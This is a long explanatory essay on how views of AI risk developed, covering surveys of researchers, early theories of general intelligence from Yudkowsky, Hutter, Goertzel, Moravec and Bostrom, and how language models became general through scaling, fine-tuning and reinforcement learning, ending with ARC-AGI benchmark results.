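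*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but the interim report doesn't give those reasons. It mentions that AI researchers found progress "somewhat disappointing", which may be one of them, but it doesn't argue from brittleness, and it records no vote. Some panellists wanted more research on what an intelligence explosion would be and how likely it was. AAAI's president commissioned the study, and the participants were eminent but not a random sample of the field. The report is good evidence that leading researchers could dismiss the danger in 2009 without feeling much need to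 argue the point.

An earlier poll, which did not cover danger, had pointed the same way on feasibility. In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a meeting called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the summer workshop that launched the field. Participants were polled on when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to *AI@50 Survey*, by AI Impacts, a group that collects forecasts about AI, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". AI Impacts could not establish how many people answered. It also passes on a warning that many were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the same respondents as handpicked academic researchers, but the warning seems fair, since the meeting had sponsored several dozen graduate students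 and postdocs.

Ben Goertzel and his co-authors surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and published the full results in *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011). Eleven of the respondents were in academia, including six PhD students, and all but four were doing AI research. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge could not tell it from a person in conversation. But people who attend a conference on AGI tend to think AGI is possible, as AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out.

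This survey did cover danger. Respondents estimated how likely things were to go badly for humanity if the first machine to pass the test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Their answers varied widely, and four of the 21 put the chance above 60% in all three cases.

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a member of the online forum LessWrong, began emailing researchers to ask about risks from AI. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists his questions, including how likely it was that an AI with professional human-level skills would improve itself to a vastly superhuman level within hours, days or five years. He also asked how likely human extinction would be within a century if somebody created a self-modifying AI that was not provably safe. AI Impacts counts 37 interviewees, including Nilsson, Schmidhuber and a few outsiders such as the mathematician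 Timothy Gowers. They were not a random sample, since they had chosen to reply.

According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, most respondents apparently found human extinction from AI implausible. Yet among the twenty who gave full numerical answers, the median date for even odds of human-level AI was 2035. As a group, then, Kruel's experts were not relying on Lanier's argument, because they thought human-level AI could well arrive within about 25 years.

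Two surveys from Oxford gave similar dates. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled a small, self-selected group at a conference, many of whom gave substantial probability to both very good and very bad outcomes. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom approached four groups, and 31% of the people responded, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. Respondents gave about a one in three chance that AI would turn out to be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

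| Survey | What respondents were dating | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | Passing a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Kruel's interviews, from 2011 | Human level at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Doing most human professions as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

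All the dates are medians. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the four surveys drew wholly or partly on people who had chosen to attend meetings about the future or theory of AI. Together with the AAAI report, the surveys suggest that senior researchers in mainstream AI tended to dismiss the danger, while people who had sought out the subject were divided. No survey covered the whole field well enough to show what a typical AI researcher believed.

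Scepticism about danger had probably not always been the normal view, either. AI Impacts describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They split roughly evenly between those who thought the risk of an AI takeover was negligible and those who thought it was substantial.

### How the argument fared

The sceptics were right about hand-written programs, which stayed brittle despite Cyc.

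Lanier was also right that faster hardware does nothing for such a program, but he was wrong to conclude that hardware would not help with brittleness at all. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after the AAAI panel, Selman said that the core ideas behind deep learning dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He noted that nobody had predicted the advance. By then a good fraction of the field had changed its mind about how urgent the risks were, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. In 2005, a driverless car called Stanley, built by a team under the panel member Sebastian Thrun, had still driven around "blind", in Selman's words.

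Lanier's argument assumed, without saying so, that people would have to write all the important software themselves. There were already reasons to doubt this. At the AI@50 meeting in 2006, Peter Norvig of Google described a program that translated between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, although nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic. The program relied on statistics from large amounts of text. This showed that a program could have abilities that its programmers didn't know how to write down, though Lanier could still have said that translation was one narrow task and a long way from a general mind.

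His example of the neural network on Linux assumed that the network would have to rewrite its operating system to make progress. This was wrong, because training changes the numbers inside a network and leaves alone the hand-written code underneath, which is very often still Linux.

Much the same happened to Dreyfus and Allen. Nobody has written skilled coping down as rules, but engineers found that they could train a network without doing so. Understanding the brain may well be as slow as Allen expected, but engineers built large language models without that understanding. This also counts against Kurzweil, who was right about self-organising methods but expected the designs to come from scanning brains.

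### Brittle software can be dangerous

Software would not have been safe even if it had stayed brittle. An AI would presumably have to handle surprises to conquer the world, but software can kill people without having any goal. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. In some of these accidents, the software failed when the operator corrected a typing mistake faster than the programmers had allowed for.

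In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Its satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flare of rocket engines. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The system was brittle in McCarthy's sense, and Petrov's good judgment prevented a disaster.

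Lanier knew that bad software could do harm. He gave the example of credit rating, where people borrowed money they didn't need because simple programs rewarded them for it. He treated this as a separate problem from the stories of AI takeover, and it is certainly a smaller one. But the two are connected because people hand decisions to software before it is good enough to make them.

Brittleness can also help an attacker. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet by exploiting flaws in other programs. It spread to thousands of machines and brought many of them to a halt because Morris had misjudged how often it should copy itself. The program was simple and badly tuned, but it worked because the software it attacked was also brittle. The AAAI panel was sceptical about losing control of AI, but it did worry about attacks like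 this. Horvitz and Selman warned that future viruses and worms might learn about particular people and organisations and then secretly act against them, and they urged researchers to start on defences before anyone tried it.

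## What did early AI risk writers think a general mind would be made of?

The first people to write at length about the dangers of AGI shared Lanier's and Dreyfus's low opinion of hand-written rules. Unlike the sceptics, they expected somebody to find another way of building a mind, perhaps within a few decades. They disagreed about what that way would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a designed machine with many specialised parts. Marcus Hutter thought one equation captured what intelligence is, and Hans Moravec thought the main thing AI had lacked was computing power.

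### Yudkowsky's many parts

Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. At the time he wanted to build a superintelligence rather than prevent one, according to *More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of Yudkowsky's latest book.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another. The parts are like organs, in that removing a person's heart stops the whole body rather than just making it less efficient. Yudkowsky announced a draft on a mailing list in April 2002, and Goertzel and Pennachin published the paper in their 2007 book.

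The theory draws heavily on the work of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. Complicated organs end up much the same across a species because natural selection can't build on machinery that few individuals have. Suppose an eye needs five genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene turns up independently in 20% of people. Only one person in 3,125 (0.2⁵) would have a complete eye. Yudkowsky concluded from this argument that AI researchers should study what all people have and an amoeba lacks, and should mostly ignore whatever makes one person cleverer than another.

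Like Minsky twelve years earlier, he thought AI researchers were too taken with the simple laws of physics, and he called this "physics envy". They kept claiming that intelligence was really deduction, or parallel processing, or randomness. When a project built on one of these ideas failed, researchers dropped the idea. For example, hardly anyone reused the self-rewriting rules of Lenat's EURISKO, and apparently Lenat himself didn't when he built Cyc.

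Yudkowsky noticed that the popular methods were those a programmer could use without building the rest of a mind. A programmer can train a neural network on almost any problem if small improvements lead towards a solution and there is enough computing power. He called such methods "generically intelligent", but added, "Genericity is not the same as generality." A generic method can learn any one of many tasks, while a general mind can do many tasks and use what it knows about one in another.

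### Five levels

Yudkowsky's mind has five levels, each of which rests on the one below:

1. Code, which programmers write. In people, this level is the neurons.
2. Senses, such as a visual system that picks out edges, textures and movement. He thought programmers could write much of this directly.
3. Concepts, such as "butterfly", which the machine learns from experience and stores.
4. Thoughts, which combine concepts into something new, as a sentence does.
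5. Deliberation, in which a series of thoughts explains, plans or designs something.

To illustrate how these work together, he asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He himself pictured a glass pyramid with rounded edges. He reasoned that his mind must have picked out the shape of a triangle rather than its colour, turned the flat shape into a solid one, and smoothed the edges because sharp glass cuts people. All this took under a second, and he could observe almost none of it. He sensibly offered this as an illustration and not as evidence, since people are poor at observing their own thinking.

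Yudkowsky thought symbolic AI left out the lower levels. A programmer typed "lightbulb" as a token in LISP, the usual programming language for AI, and linked it to other tokens. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who don't know how addition works and try to build an expert system for it by entering facts such as "two and two make four". For numbers of 32 binary digits, they would need about 18 billion billion entries, one for each pair. They would worry about the "common-sense problem" for addition, and some would blame slow computers. He admitted the parody was a bit unfair.

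He also objected that if someone gave every token in such a program a random new name, nobody could work out whether G0025 used to mean "hamburger" or "chair". The program had only links between names, and no experience of hamburgers or chairs.

He also thought a machine must learn its own concepts. A person who has seen butterflies can recognise a new one, imagine a blue one and connect butterflies with fluttering. If a programmer writes in a definition instead, the machine gains none of these abilities, and it also misses whatever it would have had to learn to form the concept itself.

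The designers would write the code, the senses and the overall plan, and the machine would learn the rest. Evolution had produced complicated animals first and general intelligence late. Yudkowsky expected a designed AI to develop in the opposite order, starting as a "complete but imbecilic mind" whose small intelligence would help to build the next version. People called this a seed AI, meaning a small designed mind that improves its own code until it far exceeds its makers. On this view, there was no point in waiting for one part to become brilliant on its own. Fluent language in particular was a high-level ability that depended on concepts and mental imagery.

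The theory was right that a machine has to learn its concepts, but its argument about tokens turned out to be wrong. A language model receives each piece of text as an arbitrary number, much like G0025, and GPT-3 had no senses. It learned to tell hamburgers from chairs because people write different things about them, and its training text was vastly larger than any hand-made set of links.

Generic methods also became general once they had enough data and computing power. This doesn't quite refute the idea of a supersystem, because a trained network may well contain many specialised, interdependent parts that nobody designed. Evolution is a fairly simple process too, and it made the brain. Yudkowsky knew this, but he thought human designers would do better because they can plan ahead.

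### A goal that somebody puts in

Yudkowsky soon became dissatisfied with the paper. A reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that the design looked suspiciously like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that people couldn't build a completely alien mind, because they wouldn't understand what they were building. In a later essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he called this an excuse and compared it to supposing that a flying machine needs feathers because you don't understand flight.

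He says he changed his mind while writing a science fiction story about a device that forces a particular outcome without thinking or evolving. He asked himself what the device had in common with human intelligence and natural selection, and decided that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an "optimization process".

His new picture of an AI had fewer parts. The senses supply information, a model predicts the outcome of each possible action, and a utility function gives every outcome a number. The machine takes the action whose predicted outcome has the highest number. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer towards something else entirely. Here Yudkowsky clearly stated the second of the three beliefs, that a general mind is a machine for achieving goals and that its makers put the goal in. This picture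 also led him to conclude that his earlier design would have wiped out humanity by turning everything in reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

### Did Yudkowsky dismiss neural networks?

In November 2008 Yudkowsky published a blog post called "Logical or Connectionist AI?" ("connectionist" AI uses neural networks). He complained that strangers who heard what he did always asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems, as if those were the only choices.

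In the post, Yudkowsky criticizes the argument that neural networks will succeed because logical systems have failed and neural networks are their opposite. He replies that ten thousand failures don't show what will work. Many methods are possible, and some are neither logical systems nor neural networks. A Bayesian network, for example, records how the probability of one thing depends on others. It works in parallel, like a neural network, but it follows the laws of probability exactly, and people can either write it by hand or let it learn from data.

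He did think symbolic AI systems would fail, "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". But he said this followed from his theory of intelligence, and that the long record of failure was no evidence for it. That is too strict, because decades of failure by capable people are some evidence that a method won't work, though they don't show which other method will.

His view of neural networks is harder to establish. He praised backpropagation, the standard way to train them, which calculates how a small change in each link would affect the network's error and then adjusts every link slightly to reduce it. He thought it involved deeper mathematics than "Socrates is mortal" and said it worked well on many real problems. He also wrote that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years, but immediately added that this fact alone didn't justify any particular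 conclusion. His defenders say that he objected only to bad reasons for believing in neural networks, or that he thought they might work but would be too opaque to make safe.

Critics can point to Yudkowsky's comment under the post, "I'm no fan of neurons". A year earlier, in his post "Artificial Addition", he had returned to the researchers who don't understand arithmetic. One of them proposes training neural networks to add without anyone understanding how they do it. Yudkowsky meant this as an example of muddled thinking, but it is a fair description of how engineers later built language models.

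He also wasn't impressed by Google's Arabic translator, whose developers spoke no Arabic. He thought this meant no more than the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, being poor at chess. But Deep Blue's programmers at least knew the rules of chess and worked with a grandmaster on how to judge a position, while the translator got its Arabic from data.

Yudkowsky's argument in the post was mostly sound, since a resemblance to the brain is a weak reason to expect a brain's abilities. But he clearly didn't expect the neural networks he knew of to lead to AGI. In a March 2023 interview, *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization* (Fridman, 2023), he said he had not expected "stacking more layers" of transformers, the networks behind language models, to go all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought the method would. When Fridman asked whether his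 intuition had been wrong, he said yes. In a TED talk the same year, he guessed that we were perhaps zero to two transformer-sized breakthroughs away from something smarter than humanity.

Collier credits Yudkowsky for admitting the mistake but objects that his conclusions didn't change. In 2006 he expected people to craft an AI by hand and thought it would probably kill everyone. By 2025 he was arguing that AI is dangerous because people grow it rather than craft it.

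Duncan Sabien, who works for Yudkowsky's institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), replied to this criticism in the comments on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*. He wrote that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux" for Yudkowsky. He argued that a very capable system would be extremely hard to make safe even if people understood every part of it, and that deep learning makes the problem worse because people lack that understanding. Another commenter had recalled Yudkowsky favouring symbolic AI as late as 2015 or 2016, but he found the old exchanges and withdrew the claim in January 2026, calling his memory unreliable.

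Sabien's reply works for any argument that doesn't use the wrong guess as a premise, but readers have to check each argument to see whether it does.

In 2001, Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team to produce an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected this and other failed predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). The institute had begun a new programming language, Flare, to build such an AI. By 2005 Yudkowsky had a successor to the five-level theory, which he thought might let a few brilliant people succeed. Garfinkel knew of no promising later work that built on any of this. He thinks Yudkowsky's expectations came from the AI of the day, which was closer to ordinary programming, so progress seemed to depend on better code rather than on data and computing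 power.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he picked the examples because they were bad, and he hadn't properly read the 2002 paper. But he is right about the plan, which assumed a few people could understand a mind well enough to program one.

### One equation: AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, went in the opposite direction. In 2000 he described AIXI, an ideal agent with no organs, senses or concepts. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", became his doctoral student, and in 2007 they published *Universal Intelligence*, which offers a measure of how intelligent any agent is. They began from an informal definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

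> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent: a rule that chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
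- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.

Suppose there are only two environments. In both, the agent presses a left or right button ten times, and each correct press earns 0.1. In the constant world, left is always correct, and the shortest program takes 2 bits, so the weight is 1/4. In the alternating world the correct button goes left, right, left, right, and the program takes 4 bits, so the weight is 1/16. (Real programs would be longer.)

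| Agent | Constant world | Alternating world | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.281 |
| Always alternates | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.188 |
| Learns from its mistakes | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.306 |

The learner presses left first, which is correct in either world. For the second press, the constant world has four times the weight of the other, so the learner presses left again. If this fails, the world must be the alternating one, and the learner makes no more mistakes. Its score is 1/4 × 1.0 + 1/16 × 0.9, or about 0.306, which is higher than either specialist's score.

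AIXI treats every program that could have produced its experience so far as a possible environment, and gives shorter programs more weight. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward up to some future date. By construction, no agent gets a higher expected reward under this weighting.

Nobody can build AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method for finding the shortest one that fits its observations. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure length, and a perverse choice of language would make some absurd environment count as simple. Hutter knew this and meant AIXI as an ideal to approximate. Veness, Hutter and colleagues approximated it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011) with a program that learned noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a cut-down Pac-Man without being told the rules.

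AIXI is a clear case of physics envy. Yudkowsky had written that knowing a bicycle is made of atoms isn't enough to work out which atoms to use or where to put them. AIXI has a similar problem, because it defines the best possible behaviour but gives no method for approximating it on a real computer.

Still, Hutter's approach led him in 2006 to offer a prize of 50,000 euros for compressing a 100-megabyte sample of Wikipedia, because he thought that compressing text well requires understanding it. Compression and prediction are nearly the same problem. A program that gives the next letter a probability of 1/2 needs one bit to store it, while one that gives it 1/16 needs four. Language models learn by getting better at this kind of prediction, so the prize now looks rather prescient.

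### Goertzel's combination

Ben Goertzel's designs were closer to Yudkowsky's. From the late 1990s he led a series of projects called Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog. In the later ones, several components worked on one shared network of knowledge. One reasoned with probabilities, another evolved small programs by trial and error, and a third selected which pieces of knowledge to focus on.

Goertzel hoped for what he called "cognitive synergy", in which the parts of a system would help each other. A reasoning program on its own soon has too many possible next steps to consider. In his design, the attention component could narrow the choice, or the evolved programs could supply a pattern worth reasoning about. He planned to put the system in a virtual world and teach it there like a small child.

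Goertzel and Pennachin described AGI research as an attempt to engineer general intelligence "in the short term", and in a 2006 talk Goertzel argued that ten years might be enough if people really tried. The projects produced virtual pets that could learn tricks, but no general intelligence. Critics could say that the parts were wrong or that they didn't help one another enough, and it is hard to tell from the outside which was true. Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's director of research for a time, but by 2010 he was publicly arguing against its view that an AGI without proven safeguards would almost certainly destroy humanity.

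### Moravec and Kurzweil on hardware

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that most of the missing ingredient was computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he started from the retina, the part of the nervous system that people understood best:

1. A retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
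2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion.

He expected cheap machines to reach this in the 2020s. The last step is the weakest, since it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its weight as the retina. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used similar comparisons and settled on a figure a hundred times higher.

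Moravec also attributed AI's slow progress to a lack of computing power. Computers got much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but researchers used the savings to buy more machines instead of more powerful ones. For thirty years, a typical AI program ran at around a million instructions per second, which he estimated was barely enough to match an insect. He was right about programs that learn, although Yudkowsky mocked this kind of explanation in his parody of addition.

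Moravec expected robot software to retrace the evolution of animal intelligence. In *Robot* (1999) he forecast machines with the abilities of a lizard by about 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. Mouse-level robots would learn by reward and punishment, monkey-level robots would rehearse actions in a simulated world, and only human-level robots would reason and talk well. He got the order wrong, since by 2023 chatbots could discuss philosophy but no robot could be trusted to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

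Moravec's hardware forecast was much more accurate. By around 2020 a single graphics chip could carry out 100 trillion simple operations a second, the speed he had estimated was needed to run a mind. But training a mind takes far more computation. GPT-3's training used roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, which would have taken a machine of that speed about a century.

Moravec and Kurzweil both predicted that machines would overtake people, and neither saw this mainly as a danger. Moravec thought of robots as humanity's children, who would inherit the world as children normally do.

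### Bostrom's list of routes

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed the possibilities in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought AI risk to a wide audience. He listed five routes:

- Artificial intelligence: a program with the ability to learn at its core, perhaps a seed AI.
- Whole brain emulation: slice and scan a brain, work out the network of neurons from the images, and run the network on a computer.
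- Biological enhancement, mainly genetic selection. He estimated that choosing the most promising of ten embryos might add about 11 IQ points.
- Brain–computer interfaces, which he thought unlikely to help much, because the hard part is thinking and not getting data in and out.
- Better networks and organisations, which make groups of people smarter.

He thought the first two had the most potential. He estimated that replaying evolution on a computer would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second for a year. The fastest supercomputer of the time could do about 3 × 10^16, so he ruled out the brute-force version.

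Bostrom doubted that brain emulation would arrive within about fifteen years, because it needed several technologies that nobody had developed. He thought AI might come sooner. He considered it likely that somebody could in principle write a seed AI on an ordinary personal computer, but unlikely that anyone would soon have the right insight. Two years after AlexNet, he still pictured the decisive step as a programmer's idea, although he discussed neural networks and insisted that a general AI would have to learn.

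He also held a strong form of the third belief. He thought that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would almost certainly have an AI that could do everything else people can do, or be very close to having one.

### Who expected learning at scale?

Quite a few people expected a general machine to learn most of what it knew. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. A year later he predicted that thinking machines would eventually take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be a huge artificial neural network.

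In 1998 Bostrom put more weight on learning than he did later. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* he argued that fast enough hardware, a suitable starting network, the brain's learning rules and plenty of sensory input might produce superintelligence by about 2033. Neuroscientists would supply the network and the rules.

Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, probably came closest on timing. At the end of 2011 he wrote that his forecast for human-level AGI was unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. He based it on growing computing power and on learning methods that researchers would partly borrow from the brain. That same year he told Alexander Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

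Nearly all early AI risk writers imagined the learner as a robot, a child or a simulated brain, with eyes and a world to explore. Hutter's prize came closest to the idea that a machine could learn a great deal by predicting text alone, but even he presented it more as a test of intelligence than as a way to build it.

| Writer | Expected source of generality | Hand-coded programs stay narrow? | Designed, with its goal written in? | Parts arrive late and together? |
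|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002–2008 | Many interdependent parts that people design, with concepts the machine learns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hutter | One rule for prediction and choice, made practical by approximation | Yes; AIXI starts with no hand-written knowledge | Partly: people design the rule, but rewards come from outside | No; weaker versions master simple worlds first |
| Legg | Learning from data and reward, with hints from the brain and more computing power | Yes | Partly, as with Hutter | Unclear |
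| Goertzel | Several methods working on shared knowledge | Yes, if they use rules alone | Mostly; the system also learns and changes | Yes |
| Moravec | Faster computers, and robots that learn | Yes | Mostly no | Late, but in stages |
| Kurzweil | Methods copied from the brain, on fast hardware | Yes | No | Late; unclear whether together |
| Bostrom, 2014 | A designed AI that learns, or a copied brain | Yes | Yes for a seed AI, no for a copied brain | Yes, at least for language |

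## How did trained systems become general, and are they still brittle?

Fourteen years after Hutter offered his prize for compressing Wikipedia, OpenAI trained a very large network only to predict the next word. The network could also translate, answer trivia questions and do some arithmetic, although nobody had written a module for any of these.

### Why predicting words teaches other skills

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. Backpropagation then adjusts the numbers inside the network, its parameters, so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. Other skills come out of this roughly as follows:

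1. The network first learns whatever helps most often, such as spelling, common phrases and grammar.
2. Many of its remaining mistakes are in places where grammar is no help. "The capital of Peru is" needs a fact, "17 + 26 =" needs a sum, and the last page of a detective story needs some idea of who did it.
3. The text is too large to memorise, so the network does better with machinery that works in many places. A way of keeping track of who "she" is helps with novels, letters and court reports alike.
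4. Some texts contain the same task many times in a row, as a phrase book does. To predict the next entry, the network has to work out from the earlier ones what the task is.

This explains why a very good predictor would need many skills, but it doesn't prove that training will produce them. A network might get stuck on shallow tricks, so people had to train networks to find out.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, was an early hint that trained systems could become general. It could translate a little between French and English, even though OpenAI had filtered other languages out of the training text, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French.

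This surprised anyone who expected a mind to need a separate module for each skill, and especially anyone who expected language to come last. The computer scientist Robin Hill, in *Likewise! AI Presumption* (Communications of the ACM), quotes a 2021 book on linguistics and AI that still called human-level language "an AI-complete problem". Hill points out that, on this view, fluent language would be a result of general intelligence. Language models instead learned language first and got much of their other ability from it.

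### GPT-3

The turning point was GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. About 60% of its training examples came from filtered web pages, 22% from pages that people had linked to online, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. The team trained it on 300 billion tokens, which was less than one pass through the filtered web pages.

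Before GPT-3, engineers who wanted a language model to do a new task normally had to train it further on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, they could type a few examples into the prompt, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning.

One test is to predict the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76% right with no examples, against 68% for the best earlier system, but it sometimes continued the sentence instead of ending it with a single word. A set of fill-in-the-blank examples in the prompt, which showed the required format, raised its score to 86%. With only one example it scored 72.5%, lower than with none, perhaps because one is too few to show a pattern.

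GPT-3's performance was uneven. On one set of trivia questions it beat a specially trained system that could look things up in 21 million documents, but on another it did worse than a smaller model trained for the task. It chose the sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions 79% of the time, compared with about 96% for people. Yudkowsky had imagined researchers who wanted to train a network to add without understanding addition themselves, and GPT-3 did learn some addition from its training. It could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but it got three-digit sums right about 80% of the time and five-digit sums only about 10% of the time.

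Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the prompt or recognised one from its training, and people still argue about this.

### A scaling law

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes and found that prediction improved smoothly with computing power. They relied on an earlier scaling law, a formula for how much a model improves as it grows, which favoured very large models and rather little text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and replaced it with this one:

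> L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in training.
- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. The 1.69 is the part that no model can remove, because people's writing is partly unpredictable.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (D), so the loss is 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25, or about 2.00. That corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in seven. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by only 0.013, while doubling the text would lower it by 0.044, so GPT-3 was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about as much computation.

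The constants are rough. A 2024 reanalysis by Epoch AI got noticeably different ones, though these also imply that GPT-3 needed more text. The bigger limitation is that the formula predicts loss, not skills, so nobody can tell from a 0.04 drop in loss whether a model has learned to add five-digit numbers.

No single formula has replaced the 2022 scaling law. Companies now often train small models on far more text than they would under that law, because small models are cheaper to run. They also use a great deal of computation for later stages of training and for letting the model reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, attributes it to years of work on pretraining (learning to predict text), reinforcement learning and alignment.

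### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A model that has only been pretrained just continues text. If someone asks it a question, it may add more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. This mostly brings out abilities the model already has.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model can find methods that nobody showed it, because it is no longer copying examples. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had rewarded a pretrained model mainly for correct final answers. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about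 16% to over 70%, and during training it began to write out long chains of reasoning and go back over its own steps.

The method works best where answers are easy to check, which helps explain why recent models are so much better at mathematics and programming than at tasks like judging a short story.

### Can trained systems handle the unforeseen?

Early chatbots could be brittle in both of McCarthy's ways, because they failed on unfamiliar cases and didn't detect the failure. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh tried ChatGPT on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant is more likely to win the car by switching. ChatGPT explained this perfectly. Haigh then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching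 doesn't help. ChatGPT advised switching in all six, including one in which the host reveals the car.

Any published puzzle may end up in the next model's training text, so a good test needs new ones. François Chollet, a French AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests around new puzzles and keeps some of them private. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

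ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses simple games with no instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts by the two models.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
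|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | GPT-5.2, with extra software from the company Poetiq | 75% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best models available | under 1% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
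| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The December 2025 score comes from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The November 2026 scores come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

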